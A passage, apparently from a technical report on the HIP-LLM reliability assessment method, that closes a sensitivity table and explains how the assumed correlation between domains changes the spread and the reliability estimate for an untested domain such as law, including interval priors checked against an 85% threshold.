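| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 14.7% | 80% |
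| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 15.5% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 16.3% | 72% |

The overall spread depends much less on whether the correlation is 0.5 or 0.7 than on whether it is 0 or 0.3. Even a weak correlation removes most of the cancelling between ten domains, so an assessor can avoid the largest error without knowing the correlation precisely. The estimate for an untested domain changes more steadily, by about 4 points for each change of 0.2 in the correlation, so its exact value matters more there.

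HIP-LLM already lets assessors give intervals for its other priors, and they could do the same for the correlation. With a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, the reliability estimate for law, which is untested, would be between 76% and 84%, compared with 88% under independence. An assessor who requires 85% would find that the model meets the standard under independence but falls short at every correlation in the interval, so they wouldn't need to choose a single value.
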